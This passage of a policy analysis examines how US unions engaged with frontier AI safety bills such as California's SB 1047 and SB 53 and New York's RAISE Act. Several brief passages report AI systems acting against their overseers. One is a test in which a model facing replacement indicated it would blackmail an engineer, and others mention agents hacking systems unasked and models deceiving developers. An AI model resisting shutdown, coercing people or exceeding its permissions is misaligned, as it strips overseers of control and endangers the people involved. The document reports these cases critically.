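| Testing before and during use | Workplace AI law or frontier AI bill | Yes, for catastrophic dangers | Only if the law covers developers |
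| Liability for harm | Civil liability with penalties | Yes, in SB 1047 | Yes, if the law covers developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Employment law or frontier AI bill | Yes | Yes, for their own staff |

The two programs are most alike in the last three rows, but even there the same word can refer to different demands. A union that asks for testing may want to know whether scheduling software discriminates against older workers, while a safety group wants to know whether a model can plan a cyberattack. One law could require both tests, but they call for different experts and happen at different times, the first when an employer brings in the software and the second before the developer releases the model.

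Whistleblower protection is the easiest demand for unions and AI safety campaigns to share, since one law could cover both an engineer who reports a hidden test result and a warehouse worker who reports unsafe software. Liability could also serve both groups, because a developer that expects to pay for harm to workers or cities has a reason to prevent it. That incentive is weaker for very large catastrophes, since no company could pay for all the damage.

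A legislature could pass all the measures in the other rows alongside a frontier AI bill. But a union that has to choose where to send its lobbyists will normally choose the bill that helps its members directly.

### The split over data centers

Unions disagree about AI partly because their members do different work. Data centers, which house the computers used to train and run AI models, provide jobs for electricians, ironworkers and other construction workers. But the software that runs in them may replace clerks, translators and call-center staff. A federation that represents all of these people can't oppose data center construction without hurting some of its members.

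Sanders repeated his call for a moratorium on data center construction at the Capitol Hill event in April 2026, where he appeared with Shuler, Weingarten, the presidents of the auto workers' and flight attendants' unions and the National Education Association, and a leader of National Nurses United. Several accounts give the impression that the union leaders joined the call. Futurism wrote that they presented a united front and were "renewing Sanders’ call for a pause on AI development". The OECD's *US Labor Leaders Warn of AI's Potential Threat to Jobs and Society*, an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, described Shawn Fain of the auto workers and others as wanting a moratorium on data centers.

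The union leaders' reported remarks at the event don't show that they backed Senator Sanders's moratorium on building data centers. The American Federation of Teachers, which took part, credits the moratorium only to Sanders in its account. Fain said AI would "either work for the working class" or not work at all. Shuler called the race to deploy AI at all costs reckless and dangerous. Sara Nelson of the flight attendants came closest to calling for a halt, saying "we’re not going to take one step forward until regulation is in place", but that isn't an endorsement of a ban on building data centers. Several of the leaders wanted strong regulation, and some may have endorsed Sanders's bill elsewhere.

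When Mueller suggested in June that Shuler would not support a data-center moratorium, she agreed, answering "No." Delegates had debated the question at the AFL-CIO's convention that month and agreed not to let it set workers against communities. Their conditions for construction were that data centers pay their fair share, take care with water and electricity, have local support, and provide good union jobs. Shuler summed this up as "we can have both".

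This compromise suits the building trades well because it keeps the work and asks for more of it to be union work. It offers less to members whose jobs the software might replace. The trades' greater influence is understandable, since people tend to lobby harder for a specific job they expect to get than against a possible job loss. An electrician knows which construction site will employ him next year, whereas an office worker has only a forecast that AI may eventually replace her.

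Shuler also said companies might move data centers abroad. A moratorium would then put American construction workers out of work without stopping developers from training larger models. This is a serious objection on catastrophic-risk grounds too, though a weaker one if the best chips and engineers remained hard to move.

Frontier AI bills avoid most of this dispute because requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents doesn't stop construction. The Iron Workers, whose members help put up large buildings, supported SB 1047, and a district council of the union supported SB 53. The building trades can therefore accept duties on developers far more easily than limits on computing power.

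### The teachers' union and the call for a pause

The clearest union support for rules on catastrophic risk in 2026 came from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has 1.8 million members in education, health care and public services. Its president, Weingarten, appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. Five days later, in the AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), she urged officials to make safety as important as innovation. VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quoted her as saying that warnings of rogue AI agents that could dominate or even extinguish humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction".

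The timing suggests that Weingarten was responding to news about AI itself. That month, according to Roll Call, public concern about safety had grown after warnings from the industry and reports that AI agents had hacked systems without being asked. Her concern did not depend on an argument that job losses would lead to catastrophe. In April she had said that the issue was "not just about jobs" and that a human being had to be in charge of society. Her union also had an economic concern. On 15 September it asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to investigate the financial risks of the AI industry's borrowing, because a crash could damage its members' retirement savings.

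On 1 December, Weingarten (2026) went further in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*. She called for an immediate pause, until enforceable safeguards were in place and outsiders had verified them, on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks. She also wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities without meaningful human oversight. Her position is much closer to PauseAI's than to SB 53, and it goes well beyond the AFL-CIO's principles.

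Weingarten's call leaves open which systems are dangerous enough to pause, and the arguments over SB 1047's cost and computing thresholds showed how hard it is to write that into law. She stated a position but did not propose a bill. Because she wrote in the first person, her call is better evidence of her own views than of how far her members would go.

Critics also have doubts because AI companies pay for one of the union's main projects. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI joined the AFT in creating the National Academy for AI Instruction, a five-year, $23 million project to train teachers. In *An Uncomfortable Union*, Cherkin and Champney compared this to a tobacco company paying for courses on nicotine addiction. They argued that companies hoping to push AI into schools, and eventually replace teachers, shouldn't fund the organization that protects them.

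Spread over five years, the $23 million comes to $4.6 million a year, or about $2.50 per member, which is modest for a union of that size. Even a modest sum can buy access and goodwill, so the union's conduct since then is a better test of whether the money influenced it. Sparks (2026) reported in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* that in May 2026 Weingarten called for a ban on AI tools for elementary school pupils and on companion chatbots for children under 16. She said the companies had kept their promise not to influence the academy's teaching, but had been slower to accept its privacy and safety standards because they would have to change their products.

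If the companies hoped to buy the union's silence, they failed, because by December its president wanted to halt some of their most important work. A subtler influence is harder to rule out. *In Pivot, Teachers Union Pitches 'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On' Plan* (Jones and Beam, 2026) noted that she had stopped short of a technological blackout for young pupils, and the union still wants older students to use AI under a teacher's supervision. Her pause would not affect the academy either, because she distinguishes AI that helps a teacher teach from autonomous systems that could escape human oversight. But many teachers who received no company money would make the same distinction.

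Weingarten also supports Kelly's bill, so she is asking for both a tax on AI companies' profits and a pause on the systems those companies expect to be most profitable. The two are compatible in the short run, because the government could still tax profits from advertising and from models already released. If the pause lasted for years, however, the excess-profits tax might raise much less for Kelly's fund than planned.

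## What did labor support add to the campaigns after SB 1047?

In 2025 labor bodies backed both of the frontier AI bills that became law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Most did little more than sign on in support. The exception was a New York public employees' union, whose president co-wrote a newspaper article with the RAISE Act's sponsor. The article discussed viruses and building codes, not jobs. Both laws would probably have passed without labor's help.

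### California: three names on a list

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 from the start. In April 2025 it was a small bill that would protect whistleblowers at AI companies and set up a body to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047. Senate Judiciary Committee staff listed 16 supporters that month, including the sponsors. Most were AI safety groups, and none was a union. Nobody had registered opposition, and the bill had passed its first committee 13 to 0.

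In July, Senator Scott Wiener was steering a much larger version of his bill, with duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, through the Assembly. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described its backers as "a broad coalition of technology advocacy groups". In September the same committee's staff added labor and Anthropic. So the unions registered their support after the April hearing, probably over the summer. By then the bill was already doing well without them, having passed the Senate 37 to 0.

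The September list has 56 entries, three of which are versions of Encode's name. The labor organizations are SEIU California, the California Federation of Labor Unions and a district council of the Iron Workers. At least nine entries are groups for parents, children or young people, so a legislator who skimmed the list would have noticed a children's coalition before a labor one. But the federation carries more weight than a single entry suggests, because it represents many unions.

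No union that stayed out of the fight over SB 1047 seems to have supported SB 53. The food workers' union, which supported SB 1047, isn't on the 11 September list of SB 53's supporters, and neither is SAG-AFTRA. SAG-AFTRA may have had nothing to do with SB 53, or it may have waited for the bill to reach the governor, as it did in 2024, which would have been too late for the list.

The three labor bodies left little record of why they signed. Committee staff usually print a supporter's argument in their analyses, but they quoted the sponsors and their allies in April and July, and Anthropic in September. After the legislature passed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office published a collection of endorsements, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*. It quoted eight people, including university researchers, software founders and the head of AI at Common Sense Media, a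 children's advocacy group, but nobody from a union. Several of the eight answered Newsom's complaint about the "chilling effect" of SB 1047 by saying that openness about risk would help the industry, a point a union leader would have been poorly placed to make.

### What SB 53 gave to labor

The CalCompute consortium has 14 unpaid members, including three whom the Speaker of the Assembly appoints from "impacted workforce labor organizations". Of the others, four come from universities and national laboratories, four are technology experts, and three represent the public interest. The consortium must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 on what the cluster would cost, who should run it and who could use it. The report must also cover the state's technology workforce and how the project could give priority to existing public employees. The consortium dissolves after it submits the report.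 These provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them.

Labor got about a fifth of the seats on a temporary consortium that plans a computing cluster, but no power over any AI company. The part about public employees has some value for a union like SEIU, which represents many of them. The University of California, where the consortium must try to place the cluster, also registered support for the bill.

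The order of events suggests that the seats were not given in exchange for the unions' endorsement. Before any union had registered, the April version already had a 14-member consortium with three members chosen by the Speaker, and it directed the planners to consider public-sector workers. If there was a bargain, it probably dates from 2024, when the final text of SB 1047 opened the consortium to the same kind of labor organizations.

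SB 53 gives unions no comparable role in its safety rules. Each year the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that decide which developers the law covers, and it must take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The committee staff's list of these groups doesn't include unions.

None of the bill's duties deal with job loss, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called AI's possible effects on "labor displacement, inequality, democracy, and human rights" profound. The duties to publish a plan, assess a model and report internal testing all concern catastrophic risk, and the definition of that term leaves out layoffs. Someone might argue that lost wages are financial damage, but that became harder in July, when the committee proposed removing "rights in money" from the definition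 and leaving only damage to property.

A union could still use one part of the law, which lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But that term covers stolen models, deaths, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, so a call center dismissing its whole staff would not qualify.

The whistleblower section comes closest to ordinary labor law, so if unions had bargained hard over the text, one would expect their influence to show there. But the legislature dropped contractors from the section before the final vote, which means unions either didn't press to keep them or tried and failed.

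### New York: a union president argues about viruses

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill. In May 2025 Senator Kristen Gonzalez presented it in Albany with six other AI bills, joined by representatives of the state AFL-CIO and the Public Employees Federation (PEF), a union of state employees. Their presence alone does not show that labor was behind the RAISE Act from the beginning.

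Their remarks in the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Legislators Announce Transformative AI Legislative Package* (2025) were about jobs and human decision-making rather than frontier models. Mario Cilento, the president of the state AFL-CIO, thanked the sponsors of a bill on automated decisions by government agencies and said AI was not a replacement for "human judgment or jobs". Christopher Ford of PEF said that people who understood the impact of decisions should make them. The package also contained a bill that would make some businesses assess the effects of their AI, and another that would deny film tax credits to productions that displaced employees by using AI. Labor therefore had several reasons to take part besides frontier models.

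The legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June. Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on it for six months, and in the autumn its supporters focused their efforts on her.

PEF's president, Wayne Spence, made the most serious contribution by any union leader. In *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, Bores and Spence (2025) started from the idea that a public employee's basic job is to keep the public safe and healthy. They warned that leading AI companies had released models that could help develop "biohazards and viruses", and that AI systems in experiments often threatened staff to avoid being shut down. The bill would make developers follow safety protocols, report problems quickly and give state officials the information they needed. Bores and Spence argued that regulation need not slow progress, since building codes don't stop construction. They compared the bill to asbestos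 and lead inspections, and said governments had acted too late on financial markets, data privacy and social media.

In the article, Spence spoke as somebody responsible for public safety. He never mentioned layoffs, though as a union leader he could have warned that AI would take the jobs of caseworkers and clerks. The safety argument suits a union of public employees better than most other unions, because an inspector can say with some authority that rules prevent disasters. It gave the campaign a new kind of messenger, who was neither an AI scientist nor a celebrity.

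Some of the argument is less rigorous than it sounds. The best-known threat of this kind came in a test of one of Anthropic's models, which the California committee's staff also described. Researchers let the model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and it indicated that it would blackmail him. The result is alarming, but the researchers had designed the scenario to tempt the model.

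The comparison with inspections is also generous to the bill. An asbestos inspector applies a government standard, whereas the RAISE Act requires each large developer to write and follow its own safety plan. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the final law does create an office in the Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations, so New York may end up closer to real inspection than California. That office would presumably employ public workers, the kind PEF represents, but Spence did not mention this interest in the article.

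PEF reprinted the article for its members a week later (Spence and Bores, 2025). After Hochul signed the bill, its message to them changed. Walker (2026) told members in the union's newsletter that PEF had secured "the first real regulations" on the development of generative AI, although California had signed SB 53 three months before New York acted. Spence told members that the year's AI bills would protect them.

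That was plainly true of another bill Hochul had signed, which extended protection against layoffs, pay cuts and displacement by AI from staff at state agencies to employees of the state university, school districts and local governments. The RAISE Act protects a PEF member only as much as it protects any other New Yorker. The union thus emphasized public safety to the public and protection of members to its members. That isn't dishonest, since people who pay dues want to know what they got for them. But it suggests that a bill about catastrophic risk might be hard to sell inside a union without some specific benefit for members alongside it.

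PEF's timing also resembles SAG-AFTRA's. New York had already enacted protections against AI for state workers when Spence wrote his article, and Newsom had signed the replica laws before SAG-AFTRA's leaders joined the artists' letter on SB 1047. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but a union may find it easier to put effort into a general safety bill once its members' own grievance is partly settled. That would be a reason for safety campaigners to help unions with their bills first.

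### Other voices for the RAISE Act

The New York campaign produced one appeal to creative workers. Dance/NYC's *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) asked people in the dance world to press the governor for the sake of "cultural and other workers". Dance/NYC is a service organization for dancers and dance companies, not a union. Its description of the bill mentioned no rule on copying or paying artists, and the bill had none. Whistleblower protection would help a dancer only if she also worked for an AI developer. The alert shows how a campaign can stretch an economic argument beyond what a bill does, and a supporter who believed it would have been disappointed in the law.

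Parents were more prominent than unions. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, organized a letter to Hochul with ParentsTogether that more than 150 New York parents signed. The group also cosigned a coalition letter comparing AI with social media, which the letter said had run "unregulated over our young people" for a decade. When Hochul signed the bill, the group's director, Sacha Haworth, credited parents, Gounardes and Bores but did not mention unions. The sponsors' announcement quoted no union leader. It cited an expert warning about "large-scale labour market impacts", but the duties it described were unrelated to those impacts.

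The New York State AFL-CIO, Cilento's federation, addresses jobs through other bills. Its *Legislative Alert* (2026) backs a proposal that would require employers with 50 or more workers to report every year on how AI affects their workforce, including whether it has contributed to layoffs. The state would publish the reports. Because the proposal deals with AI in the workplace, workers could see how it relates to them.

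### The national campaigns

Outside the two states, some of the support went from AI safety groups to labor. The Economic Policy Institute published a letter asking Congress for a federal framework to help working people deal with the growing use of AI. The unions that signed included the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers, the Communications Workers of America and the main union of state and local government employees. Encode and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful AI, signed too. So did Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies in Washington for AI regulation. The Consumer Federation of America also signed, so this is probably the April 2026 letter about AI's effects on workers.

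Encode and the Future of Life Institute had supported SB 53 alongside California's unions. Each side appears to have endorsed the other's project, which is a normal way to build a coalition and requires little of either side. The labor program did not change, and the Consumer Federation of America's summary contains no sign that the safety groups added their own issue to it.

Unions also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026. Such signatures give organizers a list of people to call when a bill comes up. Legislators can't tell from a signature what the union will do if a committee weakens the bill, or whether the union would give up something else to save it.

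PauseAI has tried to reach workers more directly, through its campaign about job loss and the stories its local chapters collect. That can bring in individuals who would never attend a meeting about extinction. But a translator's story about losing her clients doesn't commit her union to anything, and many union leaders have reasons to avoid PauseAI's demand for a halt. Humans First, where Alex McCoy works on building support on the left, begins its argument with the power of AI companies. Labor leaders already talk in those terms, so unions may be more receptive to this argument than to warnings about runaway machines. So far, there is more evidence of this strategy than of a coalition.

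### How deep was the commitment?

Unions commit to campaigns to very different degrees, though campaigners tend to count only how many have joined. Adding a name to a list takes an afternoon. An article under the union president's name puts the president's reputation behind the claim. Lobbying, giving money and turning out members are the deepest commitments, because the union could have put the same effort into a contract or a workplace bill. The table ranks the cases where a labor body took a public position, from deepest commitment to shallowest.

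| Campaign | Who led it | Labor body | What labor did | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Gounardes, Bores, the Tech Oversight Project and other advocacy groups | PEF | President's article with the sponsor, reprint for members, claim of victory | Biological threats and public safety |
| Pause on the most dangerous systems | AFT | AFT | President's public call, with no bill | Human control |
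| SB 53 | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | SEIU California, the state labor federation, an Iron Workers council | Registered support | None that the committee staff or Wiener's office quoted |
| Letter to Congress | Labor groups and allies | AFL-CIO, AFT, Communications Workers and others | Signature | Protection for working people |

PEF ranks above the AFT here because it backed a specific bill that a governor was about to sign or veto. Putting the AFT first would also be reasonable, because it asked for much more than the RAISE Act contains. Even PEF's effort was modest. Walker mentioned no rally, phone bank or spending on the RAISE Act, and described no lobbying in detail.

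None of the labor bodies in the table went as far as SAG-AFTRA had in its campaign for SB 1047. Unions were active in more places after the veto, but there is little sign that they worked harder for frontier AI bills in any one of them.

### Why the two laws passed

The two California bills allow a rough comparison. SB 1047 had the support of SEIU, the labor federation, the Iron Workers, the food workers, SAG-AFTRA and more than 125 artists, and Newsom vetoed it. He signed SB 53, whose register of supporters listed only the first three. Labor support probably shrank between the two bills while other things also changed, so it can't explain why SB 53 succeeded.

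After the veto, Newsom appointed an expert group to advise on frontier models. The group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, published its final report in June 2025. Wiener built the new version of SB 53 around its findings. The sponsors and their allies told the Assembly committee that the bill would put four of the report's recommendations into law, on safety practices, test results, incident reports and whistleblowers. Newsom had asked for rules grounded in evidence, so vetoing a bill that followed his own experts' advice would have been awkward.

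But the legislature didn't follow all of the experts' advice. It dropped the audits, although the experts favored outside evaluation of AI models. As the bill's business critics pointed out, the legislature also kept a revenue threshold, although the experts had cautioned against using company size to decide who is covered. So the expert group can explain why Newsom was open to a bill like this one, but not the bill's final form.

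Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 may have mattered more than any union's. In 2024 the company had said only that the benefits of the revised SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, but it urged the legislature to pass SB 53. In its letter, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", and argued that it would stop competitors from cutting back on safety to get ahead. No AI developer appeared on the list of opponents under its own name, though Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047. Trade associations opposed SB 53 or asked for changes, and some may have been speaking for those companies. Even so, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies thanked Wiener for his amendments. All this could have reassured a governor who was afraid of driving the industry away.

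Both of these explanations depend on SB 53's lighter duties. Anthropic cited them as a reason for its support, and noted that it and other frontier companies already did most of what the bill required. SB 53 doesn't require developers to prove that their models are safe or to keep the ability to shut them down, and Wiener's office emphasized that it created no new liability for harm. SB 1047 required much more, and it seems unlikely that Newsom would have signed it in 2025 merely because one company and a panel of professors supported it.

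New York had no expert group of its own, but Hochul also got a lighter bill. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, an analysis by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the version she signed as narrower and less punitive than the one the legislature had passed. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed that it largely matched California's law. Global Relay, a company that runs a trade news site, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. If that is right, Hochul could sign without much fear of opposition from the two developers, and the help of a state employees' union was useful but not necessary.

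According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), Hochul signed the bill after negotiations, a week after President Trump issued an order meant to override state AI laws. The order could have encouraged Hochul, a Democrat, to defy him, or made her want a text that companies would accept. Neither possibility shows much about labor's influence.

The best case for labor's influence comes from the six months when the bill was waiting for Hochul's decision. She heard from parents, technology companies and at least one union, PEF, which regularly negotiates with the state over pay and staffing. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gave New York an enforcement office that California lacks. Outside pressure may have helped Gounardes and Bores keep those provisions, but nobody outside the negotiations can say how much of it came from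 PEF. The union did not prevent cuts to the maximum fines, which fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones in the legislature's version to $1 million and $3 million in Hochul's.

In California, the support of three unions probably didn't decide whether Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The same year, he vetoed the unions' own bill against "robot bosses", which mattered far more to them.

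## Do jobs and creative-work demands push catastrophic-risk rules out of legislation?

California and New York both weakened their frontier AI bills before the rules became binding, while unions or performers in each state were pursuing AI laws of their own. Accounts of the negotiations attribute the cuts to AI companies and their trade associations, not to unions or performers. A 2025 US Senate deal would have suspended state laws on frontier AI while sparing state laws that protect performers. This was closer to what people who worry that economic demands crowd out catastrophic-risk rules expect, but the deal collapsed within about a day. In Britain, a dispute over copyright probably did prolong the wait for a frontier AI bill.

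### Four ways it could happen

Crowding out, substitution, carve-outs and overloading could each remove content from a frontier AI bill or reduce its chance of passing. Overloading happens when a bill takes on so many causes that it stalls or gains new opponents. Each of the four would leave different evidence.

| Mechanism | How it would work | What it would leave in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Legislators and journalists spend their time on jobs | Fewer hearings, bills and headlines about catastrophic risk once job loss becomes prominent |
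| Substitution | A governor signs a law for performers or workers and blocks the frontier AI bill | Two decisions by the same person, with some sign that one was meant to make up for the other |
| Carve-out | A group wins an exemption and stops opposing a measure that harms everyone else | The text of the exemption, followed by the group's silence or support |
| Overloading | A frontier AI bill takes on copyright, employment or other causes | A longer draft, new opponents and a later date |

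Dates alone are poor evidence for any of these. Legislatures finish much of their work in the same few weeks, and governors sign bills in batches, so unrelated AI laws often appear close together. Proof that somebody asked for a particular change is much better evidence, but it is hard to find because most bargaining over bills happens in private and the winners rarely publicize what they won.

### Leicht's forecast

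Anton Leicht set out the crowding-out argument in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* in early 2025, soon after OpenAI released Operator and Deep Research, two early AI agents that could carry out office tasks on their own. He expected job loss to dominate debate about AI.

First, people notice job losses. They know when they or their friends lose work, and the news constantly reports unemployment figures. AI could also affect many industries and regions at once, so most people might come to know somebody who lost work to it. Second, job security strongly influences how people vote. Third, politicians find the subject easy, because every major party has long promised to protect jobs and has policies ready to use.

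Leicht predicted that the first question at press conferences about AI would be about jobs, not safety or China, and that proposals unrelated to jobs would struggle to get a headline or a bill in Congress. He already saw signs of this at the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, where executives made sweeping predictions about advanced AI and journalists kept asking about unemployment. But that was one press conference, and reporters routinely ask politicians about jobs when they announce an investment. Polling gives his argument some support, since respondents to a Seismic Foundation poll ranked unemployment above AI as an important problem.

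He argues that layoffs crowd out catastrophic-risk rules, and would do so even if every AI safety group kept silent about work. He describes three choices for those groups, none of which avoids the problem.

Safety groups could ally with workers whose livelihoods are at risk, as the SB 1047 campaign did with SAG-AFTRA. That might tie safety rules to a popular backlash, but make them harder to sell to officials who want AI to advance quickly. The groups could instead ally with AI enthusiasts, and share the blame if the public turns against AI. Or they could stay out of the fight and offer technical advice to both sides. Leicht objects that costly measures need political support, so safety could become an afterthought if the groups stay neutral. If even a few groups chose a side, politicians would also stop believing that the rest were neutral.

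He also mentions that a debate about jobs might slow frontier development even if nobody raises catastrophic risk. Politicians worried about displacement could withdraw the permits, energy projects and public partnerships that help AI companies expand. Losing press coverage to jobs would then matter less to campaigners who want a slowdown, but it would matter a great deal to those who want safety tests and incident reports, because the government can't learn what a model can do from a shortage of electricity.

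The legislative sessions of 2025 offer a first, weak test. New York enacted the RAISE Act in the same year as two laws for performers and a law protecting more public employees from displacement by AI. California's legislature passed both SB 53 and SB 7, the unions' bill against "robot bosses". Lawmakers in both states evidently had time for both subjects. However, Leicht was forecasting what would happen after AI layoffs came to dominate the news, and these two states had unusually determined sponsors for their frontier AI bills. The comparison also misses any state where jobs and creative-work demands kept a frontier AI bill from being introduced at all.

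### Who wanted the cuts to SB 53?

According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, SB 53 was strongest in July 2025, when its author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add yearly independent audits starting in 2030. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had argued that letting developers assess themselves was like letting students grade their own exams. They acknowledged that few firms could yet audit AI developers, so they proposed a four-year delay.

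SB 53 then went to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee along with 260 other bills. Twice a year this committee decides in secret which bills will reach the floor. It released SB 53 on 29 August with an amendment that weakened the bill, and by 5 September further changes had deleted or replaced dozens of passages.

It is unclear who asked for these changes. When the San Francisco Public Press questioned Wiener in mid-September, he could not recall many of the details, and his staff said they were unable to name the people involved. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He added that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had talked to TechNet, a technology trade association. "Advocacy groups" might include a union, but Mebust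 did not mention labor.

For some cuts there is more to go on.

| Late change to SB 53 | Evidence about who wanted it |
|---|---|
| No independent audits | Committee staff listed it among changes made to meet "opposition concerns"; no group has claimed it |
| Top penalty for repeat violations cut from $10 million to $1 million | Listed with the same changes; business groups still called $1 million excessive |
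| Contractors lose whistleblower protection | A cosponsor said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about whistleblowers |
| Less detailed disclosure | A press report attributed it partly to the technology industry |
| Theft of a model reportable only if it causes death or injury | No direct evidence |

Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* carried the report about disclosure, citing Politico. The change to theft reporting is the hardest to explain, because it matters a lot for catastrophic risk. Somebody who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the San Francisco Public Press that a theft should be a "huge, huge red flag". If a criminal gang stole a developer's most dangerous model, the final law would not require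 the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt.

The final law lowered the maximum penalty for the worst repeat offenders from $10 million to $1 million, but raised the cap for less serious violations. The July version had three levels. A developer that knowingly created a risk of death or catastrophe would have faced up to $1 million for a first violation and $10 million for later ones. Less serious violations were capped at $100,000 or $10,000, and a developer that made a harmless mistake for the first time could have avoided any penalty by correcting it within 30 days. The final law has a single cap of $1 million, with the amount depending on how severe the violation is, so a developer that publishes a document late could in theory pay far more than under the July version.

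The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The industry got a lower maximum penalty but lost the lenient treatment of small mistakes, so the new text looks more like a hurried compromise than something the industry simply dictated.

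The bill's July text gave whistleblower protection to contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members, provided they worked on catastrophic risk. Between 2 and 5 September, legislators limited it to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said AI companies had urged Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing confidential information. He defended the result as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets.

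Here a safety group, not a union, accepted a weaker safety provision. Among other supporters, Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers in the technology industry, called the narrower scope "concerning", and Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said the clause had been "winnowed down". According to the newspaper's comparison, American laws for aviation, cars and railroads protect contractors as well as employees, and cover people who report a hazard before it hurts anybody.

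The bill lost its protection for contractors, the opposite of what we would expect if labor had traded safety rules for its own demands. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that, with the audits gone, enforcement would depend on whistleblowers and incident reports. A union that fought for the contractors would therefore also have been defending a catastrophic-risk provision.

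Unions may have been too busy to help SB 53, because their own bill, SB 7, was going through the legislature during the same weeks. There is no direct evidence for this. If it is true, SB 7 did crowd out union help for SB 53. The usual complaint is that allies' demands hurt the safety campaign, but here the harm would have come from their lack of attention.

The cuts seem more like an attempt to satisfy Governor Newsom than to win votes in the legislature. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0, and it passed the weakened one 29 to 8 on 13 September. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before, and his office took part in the talks. OpenAI had also written to him, asking that companies complying with federal or international rules be treated as complying with the state's. The final bill partly did this by allowing a state agency to designate federal rules that are at least as strict.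 There is no sign in this history that economic demands caused the cuts.

### New York: two ceremonies in December

New York's governor has unusual power over bills that have already passed. By custom, the legislature doesn't send the governor a controversial bill until asked for it, which can be at the very end of the year. The governor can then offer to sign it in exchange for "chapter amendments", a second bill that changes the first. After the RAISE Act passed in June 2025, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, explained that legislators were not legally obliged to pass the second bill, but that no legislature had yet broken such a deal. Governor Kathy Hochul had used this method on about one in seven of the bills she received.

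Hochul's first offer on the RAISE Act would have replaced almost all of it. City & State (2025) reported that her draft was nearly word for word California's SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cited an unnamed source familiar with the talks, who said the main cuts were the requirement for detailed safety standards that reasonably reduce the risk of harm, the ban on releasing dangerously risky models, and the duty to report security incidents. The legislature's leaders refused at first, then won back part of what she had cut, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December.

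Hochul's signature was conditional on those amendments. In her signing statement, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, she refers to the agreement as the basis for signing. The amending bill passed the Senate 58 to 1 in January and became law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The negotiated law differs in several ways from the text the legislature originally passed.

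| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers may not release them | No ban |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| How the law identifies large developers | By computing power | By annual revenue above $500 million |
| Publication of safety plans | Before releasing a model | Required, but not before release |
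| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Oversight | Attorney General | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by developers' fees |

The most important change is the loss of the June text's ban on releasing models that developers found too dangerous. The final law lets a developer release such a model after describing its assessment of the risks. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, records this change. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from an association of privacy professionals, covers the fines and the timing of safety plans. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, also from a law firm, describes the revenue test. The final law does improve on the June text by creating a new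 office.

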